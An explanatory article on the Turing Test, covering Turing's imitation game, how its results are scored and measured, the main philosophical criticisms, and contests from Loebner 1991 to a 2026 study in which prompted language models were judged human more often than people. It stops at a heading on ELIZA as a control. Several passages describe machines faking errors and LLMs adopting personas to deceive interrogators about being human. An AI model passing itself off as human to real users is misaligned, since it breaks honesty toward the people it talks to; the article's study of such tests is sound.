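# Measuring machine intelligence: the Turing Test and its graded alternatives

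## Turing's imitation game and the vocabulary of measurement

The Turing Test is a way of judging machine intelligence by conversation. A person exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners, one human and one machine, and tries to tell which is which. If people choose wrongly often enough, the machine passes. The British mathematician Alan Turing described this set-up, which he called the imitation game, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper for the philosophy journal *Mind*.

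People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly use measures other than the Turing Test. They give a system a fixed set of questions and count the right answers, measure how well it predicts the next part of a text, or compare its results with those of people who took the same test. Each method produces a number that can improve gradually from one version of a system to the next. People have long disputed whether such numbers measure machine intelligence better than the Turing Test does. Most of the vocabulary needed to follow that dispute comes from the older practice of testing people.

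### How the game works

Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" but almost at once replaced it with a game. Answering the question would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions simply followed ordinary usage, an opinion poll would settle the question, which Turing thought absurd.

The game is first played without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. C questions them and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly, and B tries to help C answer correctly. If C asks about hair, the man can describe a woman's haircut. The woman can say that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help, because the man can say the same. Turing wanted the answers typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter between the rooms, so that C could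 not identify the players by their voices.

Then a machine takes the part of A. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. He wrote that this question replaces the original one of whether machines can think.

The restriction to text is meant to separate intellectual from physical capacities, so that a machine does not lose for lacking a face or a voice. The interrogator may ask about almost any subject but cannot demand a practical demonstration. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, saying it could never write poetry), a small chess problem and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105621, which is too low by a hundred. Whether or not Turing intended the error, it fits his later point in the paper that a machine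 programmed for the game would make deliberate arithmetical mistakes, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

Scholars have debated whether the machine that replaces the man is supposed to pass for a woman or for a human being. Later in the paper Turing has "a man" playing B, which suggests the broader reading. Copeland (2004), introducing the paper in *The Essential Turing*, thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted a machine to impersonate a woman in particular, and cites a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing spoke of the machine pretending to be a man. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings of players in the 1950 paper, including one of two machines, and takes the variety as a sign that Turing was exploring an idea rather than writing a laboratory protocol. Experimenters have generally used a machine and a human of either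 sex.

Turing also described the game in two other forms. In a 1948 report he used chess, which suited the purpose because, as *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) explains, players can pass moves as text in standard notation, with no need for a body. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Turing's expectation that C "may find it quite difficult to tell" whether the opponent is the program or the person. In the 1952 broadcast a jury replaced the single interrogator, and each juror questioned one hidden player, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. Turing saw a risk that jurors afraid of embarrassment might answer "machine" every time without much thought. Many later experimenters adopted this one-player format, although Turing gave a standard of success only for the 1950 version, which had two hidden players.

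### The criterion and the forecast

By Turing's standard, a machine does well enough if interrogators make the wrong identification about as often when it takes the man's place as they do in the man-woman game. If the man fools them in 40 games out of 100, the machine must fool them in about 40, but if he fools them in only 20, about 20 is enough. The standard depends on the skill of the human impostor, and Turing attached no percentage to it.

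The well-known 30 per cent figure comes from a prediction Turing made eight pages later. He wrote that he believed programmers would be able, "in about fifty years' time", to make computers play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questioning. Interrogators would therefore be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. He expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, some six thousand times that of the Manchester computer he was using. In the same paragraph he stated his belief that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

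The game and Turing's forecast were easily confused because only the forecast contains numbers that an organiser can use. The "standard interpretation" given by Müller and Ayesh (2012) in *Revisiting Turing and his Test* includes the five-minute limit. According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), later interpreters often cite a pass mark of around 66.7 to 70 per cent correct identifications, though Turing set no strict threshold. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, say it is a misinterpretation to use the 70 per cent figure as a scoring rule.

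Turing's later remarks support distinguishing between fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes and doing well in the unrestricted game. Asked in 1952 when a machine would stand a chance with no questions barred, he said "at least 100 years", as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The simpler explanation is that he had always considered the first a much smaller feat, though he may instead have grown more cautious since 1950.

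The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three ways to score the game, and the choice of method can determine whether a machine passes. In a hypothetical case, interrogators misidentify a machine in 35 of 100 games and the man in 40 of 100 man-woman games.

| Scoring rule | Wrong identifications needed per 100 games | Verdict on the machine with 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast as a pass mark | At least 30 | Pass |
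| Better than chance | More than 50 | Fail |
| As often as in the man-woman game | At least 40 in this case | Fail |

If the man had managed only 33, the machine would pass on the last rule as well, without any change to the machine.

Some readers reject a percentage pass mark altogether. Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, thinks it brings back the opinion poll Turing had dismissed. In his reading, no one should be able to tell the machine's performance from a person's, even over a lifetime. Turing did not specify how long the game should last or how many games to play, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as adjustable.

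### What success and failure would mean

Turing anticipated the objection that the game is unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would fail immediately because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that "we need not be troubled" by it if a machine does play the game satisfactorily.

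In this reply, Turing claims less than people often suppose. He treats success in the game as a sufficient sign of thinking but not a necessary one, so a machine that does badly may still think. Copeland compares success to breathing unaided, which shows that a person is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds. Such a machine would lose if the interrogator asked whether it was a machine.

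For the same reason, the game cannot be a definition of thinking, though writers have often called it one. Turing used the word "criterion", and he said on the radio in 1952 that he did not want to give a definition.

Turing's 1950 paper leaves room to read the imitation game as either a thought experiment or a practical test. Gonçalves finds the word "test" in it four times and "experiment" five times. When Turing raised the question of why nobody should run the experiment straight away, he answered that he was asking about imaginable computers, not the ones then available. But he also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Later writers settled the name and made the idea more definite. In 1956 the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy discussed "the Turing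 definition of thinking". In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman described an experiment "commonly called 'Turing's test'", and in 1968 the novelist Arthur C. Clarke wrote that a fictional computer would pass the Turing test with ease. Public contests followed in the 1990s. Gonçalves thinks those contests misunderstood a thought experiment, whereas Temtsin and colleagues hold that nobody can settle the test's worth without first running it as Turing described.

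### A driving test and a stopwatch

A driving test has only two results, pass and fail. A learner who stalls once too often gets the same result as one who drives into a wall, and a barely competent driver gets the same result as a superb one. A stopwatch has no pass mark, but it measures small differences. A runner whose lap time falls from 62.4 seconds in March to 61.9 in April knows that the training is probably working.

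A graded benchmark is AI's equivalent of the stopwatch. It consists of a fixed set of tasks, called items, and a scoring rule, which together produce a number that can rise or fall in small steps. A benchmark of 1,000 items can separate a system that solves 412 from one that solves 420. The driving test is still useful because a licensing office has to decide who may drive, and a time in seconds would not help with that.

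The imitation game can produce either a graded score or a pass-fail result. A single game ends in a right or wrong identification. Over a hundred games, the machine's score is its win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, and this can change by small amounts. The game becomes a pass-fail test when someone sets a threshold for the win rate and reports only whether the machine reached it.

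An objective metric is a score that a fixed rule produces without a judge's opinion, such as the percentage of multiple-choice answers that match an answer key. "Objective" describes only the scoring. People still chose the questions and wrote the key, and they may have done either badly. A win rate in the imitation game is not objective in this sense, however carefully an experimenter calculates it, because it counts interrogators' judgements.

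The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines reliability as the consistency of a measurement when someone repeats the procedure. The professional standards in AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014) treat variation in a test-taker's score as error when it comes from different questions on another version of the test, or from qualified raters marking the same answers differently. An imitation game is open to both kinds of error, since each interrogator invents the questions and also gives the verdict.

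Luck also affects the result. If a machine's true win rate is *p* and an experimenter runs *n* independent games, the observed rate typically misses the true one by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a machine at exactly 30 per cent, that is about 14 percentage points with 10 games, 4.6 with 100 and 1.4 with 1,000. Ten games could easily produce anything from one win to six. A hundred would usually give a rate between 21 and 39 per cent, which is too wide a range to show whether a machine near 30 per cent is above or below that threshold.

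A measurement can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. The stopwatch gives consistent times, but they aren't grounds for issuing a driving licence. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. That ability, called the "construct", can't be observed directly. Lumen Learning's *Foundational Concepts* gives intelligence as an example, noting that no single act or characteristic expresses it. A score can go wrong by leaving out part of the construct, as a driving test would if it never left an empty car park. It can also include something extra, as a written test of road signs does when its wording is so difficult that it partly measures reading. The US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines bias as these two faults when they affect some groups of test-takers more than others.

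Finally, a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. A lap of 61.9 seconds is quick for a schoolchild and slow for an Olympic runner. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. "Human level" means little unless we know which people were tested, how much time they had and what help they could use.

Turing's man-woman game is an early approximation of this idea because it uses a person's success at deception as the benchmark for the machine. Temtsin and colleagues interpreted it that way and ran 37 trials of each game with no time limit, recruiting participants from one university community. The comparison is inexact, though, because the man has to pass for a woman while the machine has to pass for a human being, and these tasks may not be equally hard.

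## Why the Turing Test was criticised as a measure

In 1995, AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford told an international AI conference that the Turing Test belonged in the history books. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), they took Turing to be proposing a definite goal for research, and argued that it was a poor goal and a badly designed experiment. Philosophers and psychologists had already criticised the test on other grounds. Some of their objections apply to any use of the test, while others matter only when someone runs it to measure something. Much of the disagreement over the test comes from confusing these two kinds of objection.

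### Looking for a difference and finding none

Psychology students learn early not to design an experiment in which the hoped-for result is finding no difference, because failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. Statisticians call the assumption of no difference the null hypothesis. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a drug has no side effects, gives it to six people and sees none. The drug may be harmless, but the researcher may also have tested too few people or looked for the wrong symptoms.

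Hayes and Ford pointed out that a machine passes the imitation game when the interrogator finds no difference between it and a person, so a pass could mean either that the machine is intelligent or that the interrogator asked weak questions. To rule out weak questions, someone would have to say which questions are good tests of intelligence. That comes close to defining intelligence, which Turing had hoped to avoid.

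The man-woman game illustrates this criticism. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that adult American women use more colour words than men, and distinguish crimson from scarlet where a man would just say red. An interrogator who knows this can ask about colours, but a man who knows it can prepare his answers. Nobody knows how many such differences there are, and further research could always supply a better question, so the game has no natural stopping point.

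Oppy and Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reply that Turing specified ordinary interrogators because a specialist might find all the differences between a machine and a person that have nothing to do with intelligence. They also treat a pass as evidence rather than proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on the interrogators' skill. In a hypothetical example, an intelligent machine would pass a session half the time. If careless interrogators let an unintelligent machine pass 25 per cent of the time, a pass would double the odds that the machine is intelligent. If skilled interrogators let one pass only 1 per cent of the time, a pass would multiply the odds by 50. Turing gave no figures of this kind, and Oppy and Dowe admit that this leaves the test greatly underspecified.

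So a null result can be informative if someone has checked how well the interrogators can spot a machine. Some later experimenters did this by including a machine known to be weak and seeing whether the interrogators identified it. Hayes and Ford's objection still applies to any run of the game without such a check.

### Complete success or nothing

Hayes and Ford went on to say that the imitation game "can test only for complete success". They described a man who fails to seem feminine in a tenth of what he says. He would almost always lose, they thought, although he is most of the way there. (They also misreported the forecast. They had Turing asking for a machine that succeeds 70 per cent of the time, when his figures imply 30, and a 70 per cent mark is a good deal closer to complete success.)

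Some arithmetic shows how far the critics were right. If one slip gives a player away and every answer has the same independent chance *s* of containing one, the chance of giving *n* answers without a slip is (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

| Chance of a slip per answer | No slip in 5 answers | No slip in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 30% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% |

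An interrogator who has caught no slip still has to guess, so a player's win rate would be about half its chance of finishing the game without a slip. Oppy and Dowe point out that the length of the game matters, and a man with a 10 per cent slip rate gets through a five-answer game without a slip more often than not. The score also climbs as slips become rarer, so it is not strictly all or nothing. But a machine that cuts its slip rate from 50 to 30 per cent, which is a large improvement, still has a win rate of practically zero in a twenty-answer game. The long game reveals progress only among players who are already close to human. A shorter game reveals it earlier, but gives the interrogator less evidence.

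Oppy and Dowe also suggest repairing the test by asking interrogators for probabilities instead of verdicts. An interrogator might say there is a 75 per cent probability that A is the machine. If an interrogator's certainty fell from 99 to 90 per cent, that would show an improvement in the machine that a verdict would hide.

The psychologist Robert French argued that a good test should reflect differences in degree of intelligence, at least roughly. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) observes that spiders have a little intelligence, sparrows have more, dogs and monkeys have more still, and eight-year-old children have less than adults. In the imitation game, a spider and a dog both score zero. No change to the scoring would fix this, because even an interrogator who answered in probabilities would be equally certain that each was not human. A machine with the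 mind of a dog would also score zero, though Hayes and Ford thought it would be interesting to build and might be useful in a car.

Whether researchers need partial scores at all is a separate dispute. According to *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a survey of the alternatives by the AI theorists Legg and Hutter (2007), machines at the time were so far from passing the full test that it could offer little guidance.

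### The judge as part of the instrument

The result of the imitation game depends partly on the judge, whereas a good measure should give the same result whoever administers it. Legg and Hutter list this among the test's practical faults. Judges have accepted clearly unintelligent programs as human, and in one early contest a judge classed a person as a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

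The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described how a sharp judge may mark down an intelligent machine for some machinelike habit, while a trusting judge may accept a program with no intelligence. His example of the second error was ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA searched each message for key words in a ranked list. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so anyone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" got a stock question about fathers. ELIZA could also swap "you" and "I" to turn a remark back on the user, and it produced an all-purpose line when nothing matched. Although about two hundred lines of code are enough for this, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA privately.

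Judges' expectations also change as machines improve. Hayes and Ford recall that Pascal's calculating machine astonished European academics because few people then could do arithmetic, and that rapid mental calculation still counted as a sign of intellectual talent during the Second World War. Nobody now takes a correct sum as evidence that a person produced it. Similarly, some early users found ELIZA's conversation quite human, but by the 1990s judges recognised a program as soon as its replies sounded like ELIZA's. Win rates from 1970 and 2020 would therefore not be comparable, even under identical rules.

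The ELIZA example is weaker than it looks because, as Oppy and Dowe note, fooling someone who isn't on guard is much easier than surviving questions from a person who knows that one of the two players is a machine. The wider point about judges is harder to answer. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, replies that Turing was aware of it. Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, and that someone who has worked out its rules will see no intelligence in it. Experts on machines would tend to explain a success away. People now call this the AI effect, in which a task seems to need intelligence until a machine can do it. On Gonçalves's reading, Turing's choice of ordinary people as judges made a pass coincide with a change in public opinion.

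This explains the choice of judges, but it also implies that the result depends on them. Judges with shifting standards are suitable for finding out when people will start to call machines intelligent, but not for comparing this year's system with last year's.

### Judging aircraft by their likeness to birds

French thought a machine that passed the Turing Test would certainly be intelligent, but only in the manner of someone who had lived a human life in the interrogator's own culture. He compared the test to one devised on an imaginary island where seagulls are the only things that fly. Two philosophers there try to define flight and fail, because a thrown pebble moves through the air, smoke stays aloft, and penguins have wings and feathers. Instead, they track a seagull and a candidate machine on radar screens, run any experiment they like, and certify that the machine flies if they can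 never tell the two apart. This Seagull Test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, and perhaps even seagulls from anywhere else.

Hayes and Ford drew the same comparison from the history of aviation. Early inventors put beaks on their machines, and a textbook was still recommending flapping wings in 1911. Imitating birds was sensible enough while nobody knew how they flew. The Wright brothers instead separated the problems of power, lift, stability and control and solved them one at a time, using unbirdlike devices such as box kites and launch catapults. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound but can't land on a branch. Hayes and Ford thought that a useful program would likewise be far too good at some things and strangely bad at others. They compared disguising this to pass the Turing Test to gluing a beak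 and feathers onto an aeroplane.

The comparison with flight has limits. The Wrights could stop imitating birds because engineers could define and measure lift and stability without reference to birds. Critics of the Turing Test had no agreed list of such properties for intelligence. French acknowledged this, and thought the field might need a test less than a theory of intelligence built on abilities such as forming categories, learning concepts and adapting them to new surroundings.

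### Questions that only a human life could answer

French's most original claim was that an interrogator can't help testing for humanness. He called a question subcognitive if the answer reveals the unconscious associations that people build up through experience. Some of these questions depend on timing. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after "dog". An interrogator could measure this effect in a group of people the day before the game, set both players the same task, and identify the human as the player whose results were closer to the group's averages.

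Other questions look like ordinary conversation. The interrogator asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, then asks the players the same questions. French expected people to dislike the cereal name, which recalls "ugh" and "blob", and to find the bear's name rather sweet, because it recalls "snugly" and "cuddly". A dictionary would not help, because neither word exists. The interrogator can also use real words, for example by asking for ratings of pens as weapons or dry leaves as hiding places.

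French argued that banning such questions wouldn't work, because questions about categories, analogies and jokes draw on the same associations. A ban strict enough to exclude them all would leave little beyond simple factual questions, such as the capital of France. He imagined a being just like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Cycling, crawling and wearing long trousers would feel different to it, so its associations would give it away in the game, though nobody thinks the position of the eyes has anything to do with intelligence. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) added a question that takes a pair of hands to answer, about which fingers can be parted when the palms are together and the two middle fingers are folded down so that their knuckles touch. Each remaining pair can be parted except the ring fingers.

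Oppy and Dowe give several replies to French. The organisers could hide response times, just as the teleprinter hides voices. Few ordinary interrogators would think of polling people in advance. The ratings may also vary more than French supposed. One of the two finds "Flugly" an awful name for a bear because it resembles a rude word from their student days. A machine that learns might also pick up the associations much as children do.

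The last answer has held up best. In 2012, French was convinced that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future. Gonçalves, writing in 2025, treats it as settled that large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, have made passing possible. He concludes that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. French had assumed that a machine could acquire the associations only by living as people do, but much of what he had in mind seems to be available in what people write.

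French's forecast that a machine would have to experience the world as humans do to pass the test has failed, at least when interrogators haven't polled people beforehand on the questions they ask. His view that the test detects specifically human intelligence, rather than intelligence in general, has held up better. A machine that passes after training on a vast amount of human writing has become very good at resembling the people who wrote it.

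### Faked typing errors

One criticism of the Turing Test is that it rewards machines for hiding their strengths. Legg and Hutter complain that it becomes important for a machine to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic, which "clearly goes against the purpose of the test". Hayes and Ford describe a contest winner that sometimes mistyped a word and then corrected it at human speed. They add that a machine facing a human rival must also convince the judge that the rival is the machine. In their view, the result would be "an artificial con artist".

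Gonçalves answers that Turing did not want such tricks. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that arranging a machine's education so that it grew into a structure planned beforehand would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. Gonçalves infers that a machine qualifies for the game only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, and that its humanlike mistakes should come from learning.

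This defends Turing's intentions better than it defends the test. It is also hard to reconcile with the 1950 paper, in which the machine gives wrong sums on purpose. An interrogator who sees only typed replies can't know how the machine was built. If eligibility depends on that, the organisers have to inspect the machine's history, and the conversation alone no longer decides the result.

Turing offered his test only as a sufficient sign of intelligence, so Oppy and Dowe call the charge of chauvinism "completely beside the point". French accepts this reasoning, and the islanders in his thought experiment also promise to draw no conclusion about a machine that fails the Seagull Test.

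Passing the Turing Test is only a sufficient sign of intelligence, so failing it does not show that a machine is unintelligent. This does not matter in an argument about whether a machine could ever think, but it is a serious weakness in a measure, because a low score should be informative. A machine might have a low win rate because it is unintelligent, because it types too well to pass as human, or because it admits to being a machine.

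### How much ground a conversation covers

The philosopher Keith Gunderson argued in 1964 that thinking covers many abilities and that winning the imitation game is only one of them. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. Oppy and Dowe, who recount the objection, reply that conversation calls on many abilities, since an interrogator can ask about arithmetic, the rules of a game, national politics or everyday problems, and the player has to cope with each. They find it inconceivable that a machine could be startlingly good at the game and unable to do well at anything else.

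An interrogator may ask about anything, but a five-minute typed conversation has room for only a few subjects, and the next interrogator will probably choose different ones. The organiser can't make sure that arithmetic comes up, as the author of a written examination can, without scripting the interrogators and so limiting the freedom that makes the test broad. This matters much less over many long sessions, so the objection mainly applies to small, short trials.

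### The machine that looks up every answer

Under the objections so far, passing the test before able judges would still be good evidence of intelligence. Block argued that even a perfect performance would not be enough. To remove the dependence on judges, he supposed that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on anybody's opinion. Intelligence in conversation would then be the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

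Block then described a machine with that capacity. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is huge but finite. A large team lists all those in which one side replies sensibly throughout, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and the machine stores the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

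Block describes a machine that always replies sensibly but "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but we learn nothing from them about the person's own skill. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it.

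Block also estimated how big the list of conversations would be. English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block didn't think this mattered, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every case we can coherently imagine, including machines that would be impossible to build. The programmers also need to know in advance how long the game will last, to which Block replied that people can't keep talking for ever either.

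The simplest response to Block is that Turing did not offer a definition of thinking, so Block refuted a claim Turing never made. Perhaps Turing meant only that any machine that passes in the actual world thinks. Oppy and Dowe find this reading natural, because Block's complete lookup table could not fit into the actual world. But they admit that it leaves a gap, since ruling out a complete table does not rule out every other shortcut. Block suggested combining a smaller table with ELIZA-like tricks, and remarked that the standard isn't so high, since most people would get bored and ramble during a long test.

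The computer scientist Drew McDermott disputed the verdict that Block's table is mindless. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he supposes that scientists have written a program that models a human mind, and that we are willing to credit it with thoughts. A second program then transforms the model automatically. For everything the judge could type first, the second program works out what the model would reply and remember, and stores the result. It does the same for every possible second remark, and so on until the hour-long test ends. Nobody has to invent any replies, and ordinary software tools already do something similar on a small scale when they calculate a fixed value in advance. The result is equivalent to Block's table. McDermott sees no step at which the thoughts vanish, and concludes that we can't dismiss the table as mindless just because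 it is a table.

Block and McDermott seem to differ over when the thinking happens. Block could say that in McDermott's story all the thinking took place during the transformation, and that the finished table only repeats the results, like the person relaying moves between the grandmasters. McDermott would treat the table as the same mind in a more efficient and very short-lived form. He also explicitly assumes that a computer model of a mind is possible. The exchange is more even than the popularity of Block's example suggests. McDermott was not trying to save the test, and he agreed with Hayes and Ford that its influence on AI research had been mostly negative.

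Legg and Hutter observe that Block's objection applies to any test that considers only external behaviour, which includes most intelligence tests. A machine could in principle pass an IQ test or a school examination by looking up answers in a table, just as it could pass the imitation game. Harnad argued in *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem* (1991) that our everyday judgement of one another has the same weakness. We take other people to have minds because they act as we do, and no test of behaviour can guarantee that we are right.

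A lookup table could pass a fixed benchmark far more easily than the Turing Test. To get through an hour of free conversation, it would need something like 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, but for a benchmark of 1,000 fixed questions it would need only 1,000. Interrogators in the Turing Test make up their own questions, so nobody can store the answers beforehand. A fixed list of questions lacks that protection and needs another. Dowe suggested, as Legg and Hutter mention, requiring a machine to hold its knowledge in compressed form, which a giant table does not do.

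### An argument or an instrument

Gonçalves thinks most of these critics misread the 1950 paper, which he takes to describe a thought experiment. Only about three of its 28 pages set out the game, while another six explain digital computers and more than eighteen answer objections and sketch a way to make machines learn. Hayes and Ford treated Turing's changing versions of the game as poor design, whereas Gonçalves thinks Turing was making concessions to particular opponents. Turing had been content with chess as a testbed until 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi insisted on mastery of human language. Jefferson had also imagined putting a mechanical turtle beside a real one, and expected the real turtle to expose the fake. Gonçalves traces the player who helps the interrogator to this scenario. He blames the idea of a practical contest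 largely on Weizenbaum, who in 1966 described his ELIZA experiment as a "striking form of Turing's test".

If Gonçalves is right that the test was a thought experiment, the objections about weak judges, changing standards and scores stuck at zero don't apply, because we can imagine judges as able and sessions as long as we like. Block's table is also a thought experiment, so it still challenges the idea that the right conversation could be enough to show thought. It challenges only the strong version of that idea, on which a machine without thought could not possibly pass. French's point about difficulty also bears on the argument, though it has since become less pressing. He noted that Turing needed machines to be capable of passing, because a condition that nothing could ever meet would be of little interest.

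Even if Turing was only making an argument, the other criticisms apply once somebody reports a result. A developer who quotes a win rate has to say who the interrogators were, how long they had and whether they could catch a weak machine. Gonçalves's reading is also open to doubt, because it has to take Turing's talk of doing the experiment to mean building a learning machine that can answer unrestricted questions as a person would. Hayes and Ford took Turing at his word and rejected the goal, but they made an exception. They wrote that nobody need reject the man-woman game as an ultimate goal if Turing chose it to make people think hard about what being human involves.

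## What happened when the test was run

People have run the game Turing proposed in 1950 and published scores. The first public attempt took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston, where programs competed for a prize founded by Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment. Shieber (1994), one of the referees, wrote a critical account of the day in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*.

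### How judges scored the 1991 contest

The prize committee thought no program of the time had any chance in an open conversation, so it made the game easier. Each hidden player kept to one announced topic, and the rules forbade the judges "trickery or guile". The committee used a newspaper advertisement to find ten judges with no special knowledge of computing, who were to question six programs and four people. On the day of the contest, some of the rented computers failed, two of the four people could not take part, and each conversation shrank from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

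Because a verdict of "human" or "machine" can't rank six programs, each judge listed the eight remaining players from least to most human. These lists gave a graded score, and the program with the best average place won. The judges then drew a line across their lists to separate the players they thought were machines from those they thought were people, which gave eighty yes-or-no verdicts.

Both people finished ahead of every program by average place, but by the line, judges mistook a program for a person in eight of sixty verdicts. Five of those eight went to the winner, Joseph Weintraub's program for "whimsical conversation", which meant that half the judges had taken it for a person. With only ten verdicts, luck alone would typically shift that figure by about 16 percentage points. A program that chatted about troubled relationships fooled two judges, and a simulated seven-year-old fooled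 one. Three judges classed Cynthia Clay as a machine, including one who thought no human being could know so much about Shakespeare.

Weintraub's program was unsophisticated and relied on the same tricks as ELIZA. When one judge accused it of being difficult, it asked why the judge thought it was "trying to make this difficult for you aren't i". This could pass for whimsy because the program was playing a whimsical character, though it would have looked like a fault in a player discussing burgundy. Shieber called the trick "PARRY's finesse", after a program by Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read PARRY's conversations alongside those of real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart, because people expect odd and unresponsive answers from a paranoid patient. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program.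 Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and checking whether the program repeated it later, but the rules did not allow this.

The scoring rules probably caused a few errors. The organisers had told the judges that at least two players were human, and after the breakdown exactly two were. A judge who classed one of the people as a machine therefore had to class a program as human to reach two. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases, but that is a quarter of the cases in which a judge took a program for a person.

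### Two hidden players and five minutes

The Loebner contest ran until 2019. Temtsin and colleagues recount that its organisers never awarded the silver medal, which required a program to fool half the judges in a three-player game. In 2014 the organisers of another event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, using Turing's 30 per cent forecast as the pass mark. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, a persona that, like PARRY's, gave judges a reason to excuse odd answers.

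Large language models scored much higher. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) tested several of them in Turing's three-player game. They released a first version as a preprint in 2025, and PNAS published the full study in May 2026.

They wanted three players because a score from a one-player game also depends on how suspicious people are in general. In their earlier one-player experiment, interrogators took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7 per cent of games. They took real people for people only 66 per cent of the time, according to Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, so the model scored close to 50 per cent but well below the human score. In the three-player game, the person loses whenever the machine wins, so a win rate of 50 per cent always means that interrogators did no better than guessing.

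The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the hidden human. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, sent the first message in each, and had five minutes before deciding which chat partner was human. The software delayed the machines' replies according to the length of the messages. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

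All the language models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with useful facts such as recent news. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 were also told to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona by trying five prompts on seven models and keeping the combinations that worked best.

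| Machine | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The highest score went to GPT-4.5 with the persona, which the Prolific interrogators picked as the human in 111 of 147 games, or 75.5 per cent. Luck typically shifts such a figure by √(0.755 × 0.245/147), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times as far in each direction, from about 69 to 82 per cent. The formula assumes independent games, which is roughly true here because each interrogator met this version of GPT-4.5 only once. The whole interval lies above 50 per cent, so luck is a poor explanation for the machine's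 lead over the people.

### ELIZA as a control

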